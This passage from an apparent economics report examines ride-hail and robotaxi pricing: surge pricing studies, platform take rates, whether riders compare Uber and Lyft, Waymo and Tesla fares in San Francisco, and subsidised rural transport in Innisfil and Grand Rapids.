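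An Uber study, *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, reached a more favourable conclusion. During an outage, some drivers in ten cities could not see the map of surge prices. Comparing them with drivers who could, the study found that the map explained between 10 and 60 percent of drivers' decisions about where to go. Both findings can be true, because individual drivers may head for a surge while the area as a whole loses cars, as others leave and some drive away with passengers. The number of cars nearby matters more to a waiting rider than why each driver moved.

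Lam and Liu estimated how much riders in New York benefit from Uber and Lyft, using both companies' prices and waiting times and public data on taxis and transit. In their model, riders can switch to other transport. Their *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy* puts the benefit at 72 cents per dollar spent, less than half the figure from Cohen and colleagues. Riders gained the most in places and at times with poor taxi and transit service.

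Lam and Liu attribute 64 percent of the benefit to dynamic pricing, or about 46 cents per dollar. Castillo's estimate for surge pricing in Houston is less than 4 cents. The studies cover different cities, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from different assumptions about what would replace surge pricing. In Castillo's simulation, Uber resets its overall fare when it can no longer use surge pricing, which recovers much of the benefit. A claim that surge pricing is worth a lot to riders is therefore incomplete without an account of what they would have paid otherwise.

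### Upfront pricing and the driver's share

In the older studies, the multiplier raised the rider's fare and most of the increase went to the driver, who then had a reason to come. Under upfront pricing, the link between fare and pay is weaker. According to Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), the app sets the rider's price before the request, while the driver's pay depends partly on the distance to the pickup. The same fare can therefore bring different pay to different drivers. Senator Mike Lee (2026), who chairs the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, asked both companies in July whether they now calculate fares and pay independently. If they do, a high fare at a busy time may reduce requests without attracting any drivers, and the results from 2015 and 2017 may not describe today's market.

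Slee (2024), in *Algorithmic “upfront” pricing*, used trip records that Chicago requires companies to disclose to estimate how far Uber had moved from taxi-style fares. Slee fitted a formula based on time and distance and measured how much actual fares differed from it. The typical difference rose from about $3.60 a trip before 2021 to $8.50 from January 2021 onwards. Average fares rose at the same time, and Slee concludes that algorithmic pricing drove the increase. But a shortage of drivers would also have produced higher and more scattered fares, and the pandemic was still disrupting travel in early 2021. Slee could not find the date when Uber introduced upfront fares in Chicago, so the timing is weak evidence that algorithmic pricing was the cause.

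*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used drivers' records to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain before and after dynamic pricing. Drivers' pay fell and Uber's cut rose. The advocacy group NELP (2025) reports that hourly pay before expenses dropped from £22.20 to £19.06, and that Uber took its largest percentage from the most valuable trips.

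In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado drivers' union to build a tool that collects records of past trips from drivers who volunteer them. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed more than 76,000 trips. The union first wanted to study the offers that drivers receive, but these disappear within 15 to 30 seconds, and photographing them while driving is dangerous. It instead chose to study the take rate, the percentage of the rider's price that the platform keeps. Organisers said the tool helped them pass a state transparency law in 2024.

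Consumer Reports has reported other estimates from Len Sherman of Columbia Business School and from Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory. The report *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) used drivers' annual tax summaries.

| Estimate by | Records | Company's share of the fare |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman | Uber, 2022 to the end of 2024 | 32%, rising to 42% |
| Sherman | Three Uber drivers with over 50,000 rides | Above 50% in many cities |
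| Princeton observatory | Trips in Oregon | Uber 44%, Lyft 52% |
| *Taking Seattle for a Ride* | Drivers' tax summaries | Uber 35% |
| Binns and colleagues, as reported by NELP | 258 British drivers | Uber around 30%, after a rise |
| Uber | Company figures for the United States, after insurance | Uber around 20% |

By Uber's figures, insurance made up 31 percent of the average fare in California and 15 percent in Texas in December 2025. Insurance accounts for much of the disagreement about what share of fares a company keeps. If insurance takes a quarter of a fare, a company that keeps 45 percent before insurance keeps 20 percent after it. The rise in that share over time is harder to dismiss, because it appears in several sets of records. Uber says its insurance costs per trip have risen by more than half over a few years, which could account for a good part of the rise.

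The take rate is a poor measure of whether riders pay too much, because a company could keep 20 percent of an exploitative fare or 45 percent of a fair one. A rising take rate might come from lower driver pay, higher fares or higher costs. The Seattle report argues that returning to a 20 percent take rate would cut the average fare from $37 to $30, but this assumes that Uber could cover its costs at that rate and would pass the whole saving on to riders. The drivers in these studies also volunteered, often through unions or campaign groups, and drivers with complaints may be more likely to take part.

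### Fares by neighbourhood and by rider

Consumer Reports describes a study that found higher Uber and Lyft fares in Chicago for trips tied to lower-income and nonwhite neighbourhoods. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics. A trip's starting point doesn't show who took it, but that doesn't explain why fares in those places would be higher.

Fares may be higher in minority neighbourhoods because fewer cars wait nearby. Pickups then take longer, and Uber says its fares reflect the driver's effort to reach the rider. Another possible reason is that more riders there lack alternatives. Hall's review reports that minority neighbourhoods bear a disproportionate share of ride-hail taxes because they tend to have fewer transit options. Since Uber adjusts prices on some routes according to how riders responded in the past, its software could charge these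 neighbourhoods more without any information about race or individual riders. Trip records alone can't separate the two explanations because they don't show where the empty cars were. *On Ridesharing Competition and Accessibility*, an outside audit of San Francisco and New York by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, found that transport infrastructure and socio-economic features both had substantial effects on supply, demand, price and waiting times.

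The strongest evidence that fares differ between riders concerns discounts. In one Consumer Reports test, 18 volunteers priced an Uber trip near Phoenix at 5:47 p.m. Their fares were all roughly between $55 and $60 before discounts and ranged from $41.21 to $56.96 after them. In Atlanta, 37 volunteers priced the same five-mile Lyft trip within a minute. Most saw a starting fare of about $12.93 or $14.99, but discounts brought some final prices as low as $2.28.

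Uber points out that over 80 percent of the undiscounted fares in the data it received were within 5 percent of the median for their route. It also says that a screenshot shows the time only to the minute and that the app holds a fare for a while after showing it. A single price change during the test could therefore split riders into two groups, but so could an experiment that assigned riders to different prices. A better test would have the same volunteers check fares on many routes at different times. If the same people kept getting the higher fares, changes in the market would be a poor explanation.

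Lyft's patents describe a score for a customer's willingness to pay, but they don't show that Lyft uses one. Discounts are the only area where both Uber and Lyft acknowledge using personal data. The economist Mark Tremblay found that the share of rides with advertised discounts rose from 8.5 percent in 2023 to 11.67 percent in 2025 at Uber, and from 1.9 to 21.25 percent at Lyft. As discounts become more common, audits of base fares become a less accurate measure of what riders pay.

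Personalised pricing may leave most riders better off. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes estimates for a platform on which drivers bid for trips. Compared with uniform pricing, fares based on each rider's sensitivity to price and waiting would raise the platform's profit by about 8 percent and leave 62.5 percent of riders better off. But riders' total benefit would fall by 2 to 3 percent, because those who mind waiting most would pay more. In a thin market, the losers would probably include riders with no other way to travel.

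### Do riders compare Uber and Lyft?

When two companies sell nearly the same trip, riders can punish the more expensive one by booking the other, but only if they check both prices. *Leaving Money on the Dashboard* (Fossett, Luca and Xu, 2025) measured how much the prices differ and how often riders compare them.

One study took a random sample of New York trips from one week in February 2024, using the city's public records, and recreated them a year later. For each trip, it used addresses in the same neighbourhoods that were about the same distance apart. Software on one Android phone requested a price from the Uber and Lyft apps, in random order, at the same minute of the week as the original trip. Both accounts were new and had identical rider details. After removing failed quotes and addresses that the two apps had read differently, the study had 2,238 matched trips.

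The more expensive of UberX and standard Lyft cost about $3.50 more on average, or 14 percent of the fare. The gap grew from $1.83 on the shortest fifth of trips to $6.74 on the longest fifth, but stayed between 12 and 15 percent of the fare. Neither service was consistently cheaper. Uber cost at least a dollar more on 42 percent of trips and Lyft on 33 percent, and their average fares were almost the same, at $24.76 for Uber and $24.45 for Lyft. A smaller test of 80 routes in San Francisco by The Washington Post (2025) also found a 14 percent gap, with neither service consistently cheaper.

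The more expensive app also tended to quote a slightly longer wait, so riders were not paying extra for speed. This is probably because each company runs short of nearby cars at different times, which raises both its price and its wait. If so, much of the price gap reflects local shortages, and it does not show that either company charges above the competitive level.

These results exclude discounts. Uber offered the new account a discount on 90 percent of the trips, and from the third day the discount settled at about 30 percent. Lyft offered none. With the discounts, this account's average Uber fare would have been around $17, well below Lyft's. Fossett and colleagues understand base prices to be the same for all users, but they could not test this because they had only one account on each app.

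The study used Comscore's app-tracking data from 4,016 devices between September and November 2023. On days when someone opened the Uber or Lyft app, they opened both only 16.1 percent of the time. This rate didn't vary systematically with income or age.

Fossett and colleagues then calculated how often riders should compare prices. In their model, a rider sees one price and checks the other app if the expected saving is greater than the cost of the time. They valued time at $28.80 an hour and assumed a check takes one minute, so it costs 48 cents. On these assumptions, riders should compare 97 percent of the time. The actual rate would fit the model only if riders valued their time at $209 an hour or needed more than seven minutes to get a price. Either way, they behave as though checking the second app costs about $3.50.

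Some riders may have good reasons not to compare prices. The Comscore figure does not separate people who have both apps from people who have only one, and installing a second app and adding a payment card takes longer than a minute. Some may have credits, a subscription or a discount that already makes one app cheaper. The price data and the behaviour data also come from different people and different years. Still, these reasons probably don't explain the whole difference between 16 and 97 percent. That difference is hard to square with Hall's statement that riders face low switching costs, because even if switching is easy, most riders don't find out when it would save them money.

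By the study's estimate, comparing prices on both apps would save New York riders about $300 million a year, or nearly 6 percent of what they spend. That averages about $1.78 per trip booked without comparing, roughly half the typical price gap, because the first app is already the cheaper one about half the time. The calculation holds prices fixed. If everyone compared, the cheaper app would fill up and raise its price, which would reduce the saving. But each company would also lose more riders if it charged too much, which could lower fares for everyone. This second effect, which the study's model does not include, could be larger.

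The two-seller example from earlier gives a sense of how much fares rise when fewer riders compare apps. When every rider sees both prices, competition leads to a fare of 1.47 times cost. Suppose instead that only 16 percent of riders compare, while the rest are split evenly between the apps and either book on the one they check or stay home. Each company's best price, given its rival's, then rises to about 1.76 times cost, close to the 1.80 that a lone seller would charge. If half of riders compared, the price would be about 1.65.

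The two companies in this example do not coordinate. Neither watches the other or punishes a price cut, and neither could earn more by changing its own price, so regret is zero. An investigator using the ordinary competitive benchmark would still calculate a collusion index of about 0.51. Real riders are less captive, since someone who hears that Lyft is cheaper may switch without checking every trip. The example is too simple to show that Uber and Lyft charge anything like 1.76 times cost, but it does show that high fares from two sellers are weak evidence of collusion unless one knows how many riders compare prices.

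Uber forbids developers from using its data connection to offer price comparisons with other services, which is one reason riders have to check the apps themselves. Lyft encourages riders to check both apps, citing the New York study. It has more to gain from comparison because it had only 24 percent of the two companies' American sales in March 2024, according to the figures in Lee's letter.

All of these studies cover large cities, except the Consumer Reports study, which covers mostly large, densely populated places. Castillo's Houston sample came only from the central 9 percent of the city's area, where trips were nearly three times as likely to have surge pricing as elsewhere. In a small town where both apps rely on the same few drivers, a rider who checks the second app might get a different price but probably not a closer car.

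## What robotaxi operators charge

No robotaxi operator seems to have given economists records like those Uber gave Castillo and Cohen. Outsiders rely mostly on prices they collect from the apps, and the largest collection belongs to Obi, a free app that compares ride prices. Obi also offers its data to businesses, and it benefits when people believe fares differ a lot between apps. Its surveys are useful for comparing companies at one moment but less reliable for tracking prices over time, because Obi changed its method between surveys.

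### Fares in San Francisco

Obi first surveyed San Francisco from 25 March to 25 April 2025. CleanTechnica's *A Waymo Costs More, But People Love It* reports that Obi collected nearly 90,000 offers from Waymo, Uber and Lyft. From 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026, Obi simulated more than 94,000 ride requests and added Tesla, whose Bay Area robotaxis carry a human safety driver. For 1 March to 14 April 2026, it used searches that riders had made in its app.

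For spring 2026, Obi (2026) published only percentage changes since December. The investment firm Social Capital gives dollar averages for May 2026 that match those changes almost exactly, so its averages probably come from the same data.

| Average fare | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | $23.24 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | $18.32 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | $17.29 |
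| Tesla | – | $8.17 | $11.49 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 13% | 27% |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27% | 34% |

A few expensive rides pull these averages up. In January, Obi (2026) reported median winter prices of $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber, $12.99 for Lyft and $7.39 for Tesla. Waymo's median was 15 percent higher than Uber's and 33 percent higher than Lyft's.

Waymo's premium over Uber and Lyft in spring 2025 depended heavily on the time of day. According to SlashGear's *Here's How Much A Waymo Ride Will Cost You*, a Waymo cost only a dollar or two more at 5 a.m., but at peak times it cost almost $9.50 more than an Uber and about $11 more than a Lyft. heise online's *Waymo robotaxis are more expensive and arrive later than the competition* gives these peak gaps as averages, but the average gaps were $4.85 for Uber and $5.99 for Lyft. Waymo riders also waited longer,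 especially in the afternoon and evening.

People may pay more and wait longer because they like the driverless car, and more than 70 percent of the Waymo customers Obi surveyed said they preferred it to the competition. But a fleet too small for the evening rush could also explain high prices and long waits at busy hours. The small gap at 5 a.m. suggests a shortage at busier times, since riders presumably like the car just as much at that hour.

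Molla reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* that Tesla's fares were about half those of the other services, but its riders waited nearly 16 minutes on average, against roughly three to six for the others. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* puts Tesla's fleet at about 156 cars and Waymo's at roughly 1,000. Axios also says Tesla is probably subsidising its rides, and a rough calculation supports this. If each trip occupies the car and its safety driver for half an hour, including the drive to the pickup, a fare of $8.17 brings in about $16 an hour to pay for the driver, the car and the electricity.

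Tesla launched with joke fares of $4.20 and then $6.90 before moving to dynamic pricing. Its fares showed no sign of surging in winter. By spring 2026, its average fare had risen 41 percent, and the daily average ranged from about $8 to over $14. Low introductory fares are a common way to enter a market, so Tesla's early prices are weak evidence of what riders will pay once several robotaxi fleets are established.

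### How operators calculate fares

Waymo lists the factors that go into its fares, but not how much each one affects the price. The list now includes demand and availability around the pickup and dropoff, which an older version of the page left out. The fare is based on the most direct route and does not rise if the car takes a detour.

Las Vegas is an exception because Waymo publishes a fare formula there, which Pow (2026) quotes in *How Much Does Robotaxi Cost?* as $9.49 to start, $1.23 a mile and $0.45 a minute. Pow also cites a March 2026 report that Tesla charged $3 plus $1.40 a mile in Austin. Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi company, charged $5 plus $0.90 a mile and $0.40 a minute in San Francisco, as Electrek reported when Waymo began charging there without listing its rates.

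| | 2 miles in 8 minutes | 10 miles in 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Las Vegas | $15.55 | $33.04 |
| Tesla, Austin | $5.80 | $17.00 |
| Cruise, San Francisco (closed) | $10.00 | $24.00 |

These fares come from different cities and years and leave out surges and fees, so the table can't be used to rank companies, only to compare their formulas. Waymo's high starting charge makes short trips expensive per mile ($7.78 on the two-mile trip, against $3.30 on the ten-mile one). A fixed charge makes sense if the empty drive to the rider costs the same regardless of the ride's length. If Waymo uses a similar fare structure in San Francisco, the fixed charge may also explain why its premium there nearly disappeared on longer trips in Obi's winter survey.

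Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began charging in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026. Its fare combines a base charge, time and distance, and Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Levy Fares* (2026) reports that the company declined to give more specifics. Zoox wants to compete with the "comfort" tier of ride-hail platforms, which typically costs 20 to 40 percent more than a standard ride, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver*. Pow cites a newspaper test of six Las Vegas destinations in which Zoox averaged $22.62 and Lyft $14.44, a gap of 57 percent. A sample of six could easily overstate the gap because Zoox may add fees at the airport and at venues such as the Sphere, as KTNV's *Zoox to begin charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* explains.

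Zoox rides in San Francisco were still free in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). Zoox needs state and local approval before it can charge outside Las Vegas, according to TNW's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*, so the free rides may not be aggressive pricing.

A Waymo spokesperson told The Verge Today that charging more at busy times "may help reduce demand" and keep waits reasonable, although one rider in Los Angeles still saw a wait of 24 minutes. A higher fare does not put more driverless cars on the road, so its main benefit is that riders who badly need a trip can still get one. Waymo does not seem to have published how much demand can raise a fare, or whether two people who request the same trip at the same moment always see the same price.

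Some riders pay less than their quote. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced Premier, an invitation-only membership for riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It costs $29.99 a month and gives members priority when Waymo assigns cars, 10 percent back on every trip (more at busy times) and up to five free cancellations a month. At San Francisco's average fare of $23.24, the cash back covers the monthly fee after 13 rides.

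Waymo's Premier membership matters more in a thin market than its price suggests. Priority makes little difference when plenty of cars are idle, but if two people want the only car nearby, the member gets it and the other waits, even if both saw the same fare. Members also have less reason to check Uber or Lyft, since they have already paid the fee. Because Waymo chooses whom to invite, net fares for the same trip now depend partly on who the rider is, which fits the definition of personalised pricing even if the quoted fares are identical.

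Waymo also returns $2.85 to riders who combine a ride with public transport (Dow, 2026, *Waymo riders can now get $2.85 back*). That is about 12 percent of an average San Francisco fare. Riders without a transit stop nearby, who have the fewest alternatives, pay the full price.

Obi's fare series has no equivalent elsewhere. No comparable set of fares seems to be public for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu.

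### Are fares converging?

In January, Obi described the narrower gap between Waymo and its rivals as "price convergence" and suggested that Waymo might not intend to remain a premium service. Most of the change came from the rivals. The gap between Waymo and Uber shrank by $2.63 between spring 2025 and winter. Waymo's lower fare accounted for $0.74 of that, and Uber's higher fare for $1.89.

By spring 2026, the gap had reopened. An average Waymo ride cost $4.92 more than an Uber and $5.95 more than a Lyft, almost the same differences as a year earlier. Over that year, the average price rose by $2.81 at Waymo, $2.74 at Uber and $2.85 at Lyft. The winter figures now look more like a temporary change than the start of a trend.

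Some of the interruption may come from how Obi collected its data. The winter survey included the South Bay, while the spring surveys covered San Francisco. Obi also notes that longer rides made up more of Uber's and Lyft's total after December, so their average fares rose even as their prices per mile fell slightly. The rises of 5 percent at Uber and 12 percent at Lyft could therefore have occurred without an increase on any particular route. Gridwise, a company that analyses ride-hail drivers' earnings, has conflicting figures for Uber and Lyft. It found that the median price riders paid in San Francisco was $16.95 in the second quarter of both 2024 and 2026.

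If the winter narrowing was real, ordinary competition could have caused it. Suppose that both cars in the earlier two-seller example cost the same to run, but riders value one of them more because it is new and driverless, by a quarter of the cost of providing a ride. (In the formula, a is 2.25 for that car and 2 for the other.) If each seller sets its best price given the other's, the fare is 1.57 for the novel car and 1.41 for the ordinary one. Once the novelty wears off, the robotaxi's fare falls and its rival's rises until both are 1.47, without coordination or any change in costs.

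The sizes of the fare changes don't fit the example well, though. In the example, the robotaxi's fare falls by more than the rival's rises, but Uber's percentage rise was about three times as large as Waymo's percentage fall. Novelty also would not wear off by December and return by March. New rivals are a poor explanation too, because Tesla's Bay Area expansion in July and Zoox's arrival in November might have pushed Waymo's fares down but should not have pushed Uber's and Lyft's up.

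The season could explain both movements. The survey ran from Thanksgiving Day to New Year's Day, a period when many human drivers take time off and robotaxis don't. Uber and Lyft would then run short of cars and raise their prices, while Waymo would not run short. Quotes for the same routes and weeks in another year would test this. So would quotes from cities without robotaxis, where holiday prices should rise just as much if the season is the cause.

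Costs are harder to check from outside the companies. Insurance affects every company, driver pay affects only the ride-hail platforms, and Waymo's cost per trip should fall as its cars get busier. Separating these effects would require the companies' accounts, or at least monthly trip counts and empty mileage.

Price matching would mean that one company's software reacts to another's fares. Average fares can't reveal this, but quotes for the same route every minute or two might, especially when one company changes its price for a reason of its own, such as a software fault or a promotion. If a rival's fare follows within minutes, while the rival's cars are no busier than before, the rival is probably tracking the first company's prices. Obi's app makes such tracking easier, since anyone can use it to see competitors' quotes. Competitors normally match price cuts, so matching an increase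 while cars stand idle would be more suspicious.

Austin would be a good place to collect such data. Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles there than Waymo's in one week of October, although Waymo drives seven times as many nationally, Lambert reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026). Data from two fleets of similar size with very different prices would soon show whether riders switch to the cheaper one and whether the other operator responds.

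### Effects on riders and human drivers

In *Beyond Automation*, Shen, Liang and colleagues measured how a first robotaxi trip changes what riders do next, using records from a large, unnamed ride-hail platform in Asia. Some riders asked for either a robotaxi or an ordinary car, and the platform sent whichever was available, so those who got a robotaxi should otherwise resemble those who did not. The researchers compared how each group's riding changed afterwards, a method called difference-in-differences.

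Riders who had taken a robotaxi made 23.2 percent more trips a week on the platform. Their trips from requests that did not include a robotaxi rose by 10.2 percent, so the robotaxi did not merely replace human drivers. Some of these riders used several platforms and may have moved trips from a competitor, but riders who used only this platform also travelled more.

The increase occurred only where robotaxis operated. In the rest of the region, riders who used several platforms used this one less. If a platform loses trips in places that don't yet have its robotaxis, the remaining trips there become more expensive to serve, for the density reasons given earlier. Outlying areas could therefore be worse off before any robotaxi arrives, though Shen and colleagues did not measure costs or service there.

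Random assignment strengthens the comparison, but everyone in it had been willing to try a robotaxi, so the results may not hold for more cautious riders. Robotaxis are also more likely to be available at some times and places than others, which could make the groups differ slightly. The findings cover the number of trips, so they don't show how much more riders would pay. They suggest why a company might sell early robotaxi rides cheaply, since each one brings in later business.

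Effects on human drivers are less certain. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares five robotaxi cities with the rest of the United States between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. The median share of the fare that platforms kept fell by 17.6 percent in the robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9 percent nationwide. (Gridwise's shares are far below those in Consumer Reports' receipts, probably because it does not count insurance and other charges as the platform's fee.)

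Among the robotaxi cities, the platforms' share fell by 3.3 percent in Los Angeles, 12.9 percent in Phoenix, 18.4 percent in Austin, 28.7 percent in Atlanta and 46.3 percent in San Francisco. In San Francisco it went from 19.0 to 10.2 percent, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter while riders paid the same. This would fit a platform that faces a strong robotaxi rival and gives up margin to keep its drivers. Los Angeles fits much less well, because platforms there gave up almost nothing. Drivers there have also worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

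Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Its figures come from drivers who share their data with the company, and operators chose these five cities for reasons that may also affect drivers' pay. The platforms' share fell more in Atlanta than in Los Angeles, which is puzzling. Uber sells Waymo's rides in Atlanta, so Waymo is partly its supplier there, while in Los Angeles Waymo runs its own app. Quarterly figures for each city, starting well before the robotaxis arrived, would show whether platforms began cutting their share before then.

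### Who sets the fare when a platform sells the ride

In Austin and Atlanta, people can request a Waymo through the Uber app. Lyft began selling Waymo rides in Nashville in September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Lyft is now offering Waymo rides in Nashville*). Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*, an analysis for investors, counts more than 25 partnerships between Uber and companies that make or run driverless vehicles.

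The companies have not published the contracts, so outsiders can't be sure who sets the fare. The platform could set it and pay the fleet operator an agreed amount per trip, the operator could set it and pay the platform a commission, or the platform could rent the cars for a fixed sum and price the trips as it likes. If the app quotes one price for a request and then sends either a robotaxi or a human driver, the platform is in practice setting the fare for both.

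The contract between the operator and the platform can greatly change the fare. In the earlier rural example, one more trip costs $6.60 and the elasticity is 2, so a single company would charge $13.20. Suppose instead that the operator sells each trip to the platform, and each company sets the price that earns it the most. The operator charges the platform $13.20, and the platform, treating that as its cost, charges the rider $26.40. Riders take a quarter as many trips, and the two companies together earn less than the single company would. Economists call this double marginalisation. A fixed rent for the car avoids it, because the platform then pays only the running cost of each extra trip.

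A partnership also changes the number of independent sellers in a city. If Uber prices both its drivers' rides and Waymo's, it loses nothing when a rider switches between them. In the two-seller example, a single owner of both services charges 1.92, compared with 1.47 when they compete. The effect in Austin should be smaller because Tesla and Lyft also operate there. But an investigator who counted Uber and Waymo as rivals would use the wrong competitive benchmark and could mistake the effect of a commercial contract for algorithmic collusion.

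However, the benefit of a single pool of cars made a shared platform the best arrangement for riders in Lian and van Ryzin's model. In a small town, one app that sends the closest car might charge a higher margin than two competing apps and still offer a cheaper ride.

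## Ride-hail and robotaxi service in rural areas

In many rural places, riders cannot count on even one app. A resident of a small county on the Michigan–Ohio border booked an Uber days ahead in 2024, and the driver cancelled less than an hour before pickup, as the resident recounts in Motor1's *Waymo Won't Go Where Americans Need It Most. But Why?*

Evidence on rural ride-hail service is scarce, and a single cancelled trip proves little. Chicago and New York publish records of individual ride-hail trips, which is one reason so much research covers those cities. Uber and Lyft do not seem to publish trip counts, wait times or cancellation rates for rural counties, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many people there use the apps or how often a request fails.

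The need for transport is easier to measure. Between 46 million and 65 million Americans live in rural areas, depending on the definition. According to US Department of Transportation figures quoted by Motor1, these areas have 19 percent of the population and 68 percent of the roads, or about nine times as much road per person as the rest of the country. At least a million households in mainly rural counties own no vehicle. Older people who have stopped driving make 15 percent fewer trips to the doctor than those who still drive.

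Buses fill only part of the gap. The bus service in the Motor1 writer's county carries about 6,800 riders a month, but it runs limited hours and does not go far beyond the county. In Grand Rapids, Minnesota, the last bus of the day left the only hospital at 3:20 p.m., according to Minter's *Self-driving cars are a natural fit for rural America*.

### Where robotaxis run

Waymo ran driverless cars in five American cities in November 2025 (Axios, 2025). The number reached 14 in September 2026, when Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it began fully driverless tests in downtown Detroit (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*).

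These services still cover a tiny area. In spring 2026, Waymo reported a total of over 1,400 square miles in 11 cities. It added nearly 250 more in late October (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Including an estimate for the three cities that opened in September, the total is probably around 2,000 square miles, or less than 0.1 percent of the country's land. Itasca County, Minnesota, which contains Grand Rapids, is larger.

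The October additions mostly extended zones Waymo already served, which is consistent with economies of density. In Los Angeles, the cars now go down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance, and in San Diego they go north to La Jolla.

Waymo's competitors also operate in cities. Tesla's Houston zone covers about 250 square miles, and Hyundai-owned Motional began fully driverless rides for Uber customers in Las Vegas at the start of December (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). In China, Pony.ai and WeRide are expanding paid driverless rides in urban areas (EconoTimes, *China Expands Driverless Robotaxis and Medical Drone Routes*, 2026).

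A Waymo spokesperson told Motor1 that the company has "no plans for rural operation at this time" and concentrates on places where people already use ride-hail. That focus makes commercial sense, but existing use can understate rural demand, because people stop opening the app if drivers are scarce and often cancel.

### Innisfil's subsidised Uber service

In 2017, the town of Innisfil, Ontario, began subsidising Uber rides as an alternative to scheduled buses. About 43,000 people lived there in 2021, in small communities separated by farmland and woods across roughly 100 square miles. Residents book in the Uber app, sometimes share the car with another rider, and pay part of the fare.

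Until July 2026, riders in Innisfil paid a flat C$4.10 to C$6.20 for a trip to or from one of ten hubs, such as a commuter rail station, and the town paid the rest. The town took C$4 off the fare for other trips. Its *10-Year Transit Master Plan* (2026) gives the results, which can be used to calculate the subsidy per trip.

| Year | Trips | Town's subsidy | Subsidy per trip | Compared with budget |
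|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52,000 | C$595,000 | C$11.40 | – |
| 2021 | 63,000 | C$732,000 | C$11.60 | 3% over |
| 2022 | 95,000 | C$826,000 | C$8.70 | 5% under |
| 2023 | 133,000 | C$1.4 million | C$10.50 | 51% over |
| 2024 | 173,000 | C$1.8 million | C$10.40 | 50% over |

Innisfil residents took about 70 percent more trips in 2024 than in 2019, a better baseline than 2020 because of the pandemic. Demand was therefore far higher than the town's density would suggest, at least at the subsidised price. The average trip cost C$16.46, of which the rider paid C$6.13. It is unknown how many riders would have paid the full amount, which is what would matter to a company without a subsidy.

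Service improved as the scheme grew. In 2023, the average wait was 5 minutes and 20 seconds, and drivers for the first time completed more than 90 percent of requests, up 18 percentage points from 2022, InnisfilToday reported. Between January and October 2024, 10.5 percent of requests went unfulfilled. Residents told the town that late or cancelled rides had made them miss appointments and trains, and that some drivers refused trips for young people.

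In theory, the cost per trip should fall as trips become more frequent. The town's subsidy per trip was only slightly lower in 2024 than in 2020, so most of the benefit of density seems to have gone to riders as better service, with little going to the town as savings. However, changes in where people travelled may hide some savings. Trips to or from the rail station at Barrie South cost the town about C$17 each, according to InnisfilToday, and they grew quickly. Some passengers also booked two trips through a hub instead of one direct trip because the flat fares made this cheaper for them, though it cost the town more.

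The scheme depends on drivers who do most of their work elsewhere. In 2023, 6,696 drivers made an average of about 20 subsidised trips each. They fit these trips around ordinary Uber work, and the town does not pay for the time they spend waiting. Innisfil can use these drivers because it is next to the city of Barrie, whereas an isolated town of the same size might find very few.

The master plan compares Innisfil with other Canadian transit systems, using figures from 2023 and 2024.

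| System | Yearly trips per resident | Average fare | Public cost per trip | Total cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innisfil (subsidised Uber) | 3.84 | C$6.13 | C$10.33 | C$16.46 |
| Wellington County (on-demand, mostly rural) | 0.09 | C$7.79 | C$21.45 | C$29.23 |
| Norfolk County (one bus route and on-demand) | 0.25 | C$3.58 | C$8.07 | C$11.65 |
| Belleville (city buses) | 29.04 | C$1.16 | C$2.75 | C$3.91 |

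Wellington County is the only one of these places besides Innisfil that offers full local service to a mostly rural population, and it pays almost twice as much per trip. Norfolk's trips cost less, but the average resident takes one every four years. So a low cost per trip can simply mean that a system serves few people and few places.

Parts of Innisfil have become busy enough for buses. On weekday afternoons, a bus between Barrie South station and Alcona, the town's largest community, would have cost C$186,733 in 2024, against C$261,766 for the Uber rides it would have replaced. In April 2026, the council adopted a plan that keeps Uber for quiet areas and adds buses where enough people travel the same way.

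### The goMARTI vans in Minnesota

In October 2022, five self-driving vans began giving free rides in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, a city of just over 11,000 people with snowy winters. The service, called goMARTI (Minnesota's Advanced Rural Transit Innovations), uses software from May Mobility, a Michigan company. Riders book by app or phone and travel between set stops.

By October 2025, the vans had provided 35,000 rides and driven 290,000 miles, according to KAXE's *GoMARTI party celebrates launch of expanded rural autonomous transit* (2025). The service then expanded to more than 150 stops, including some on the Leech Lake reservation. Motor1 reports newer figures of over 40,000 trips, a fleet of eight and average waits of 7 to 11 minutes.

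goMARTI's riders are the people a commercial service would probably miss. *The goMARTI Self-Driving Shuttle Pilot Program*, from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies, reports that by May 2024, 41 percent of riders did not use a personal vehicle as their main transport, and the vans had given more than 750 wheelchair-accessible rides. In Innisfil, by contrast, a wheelchair user has to book a taxi 24 hours ahead.

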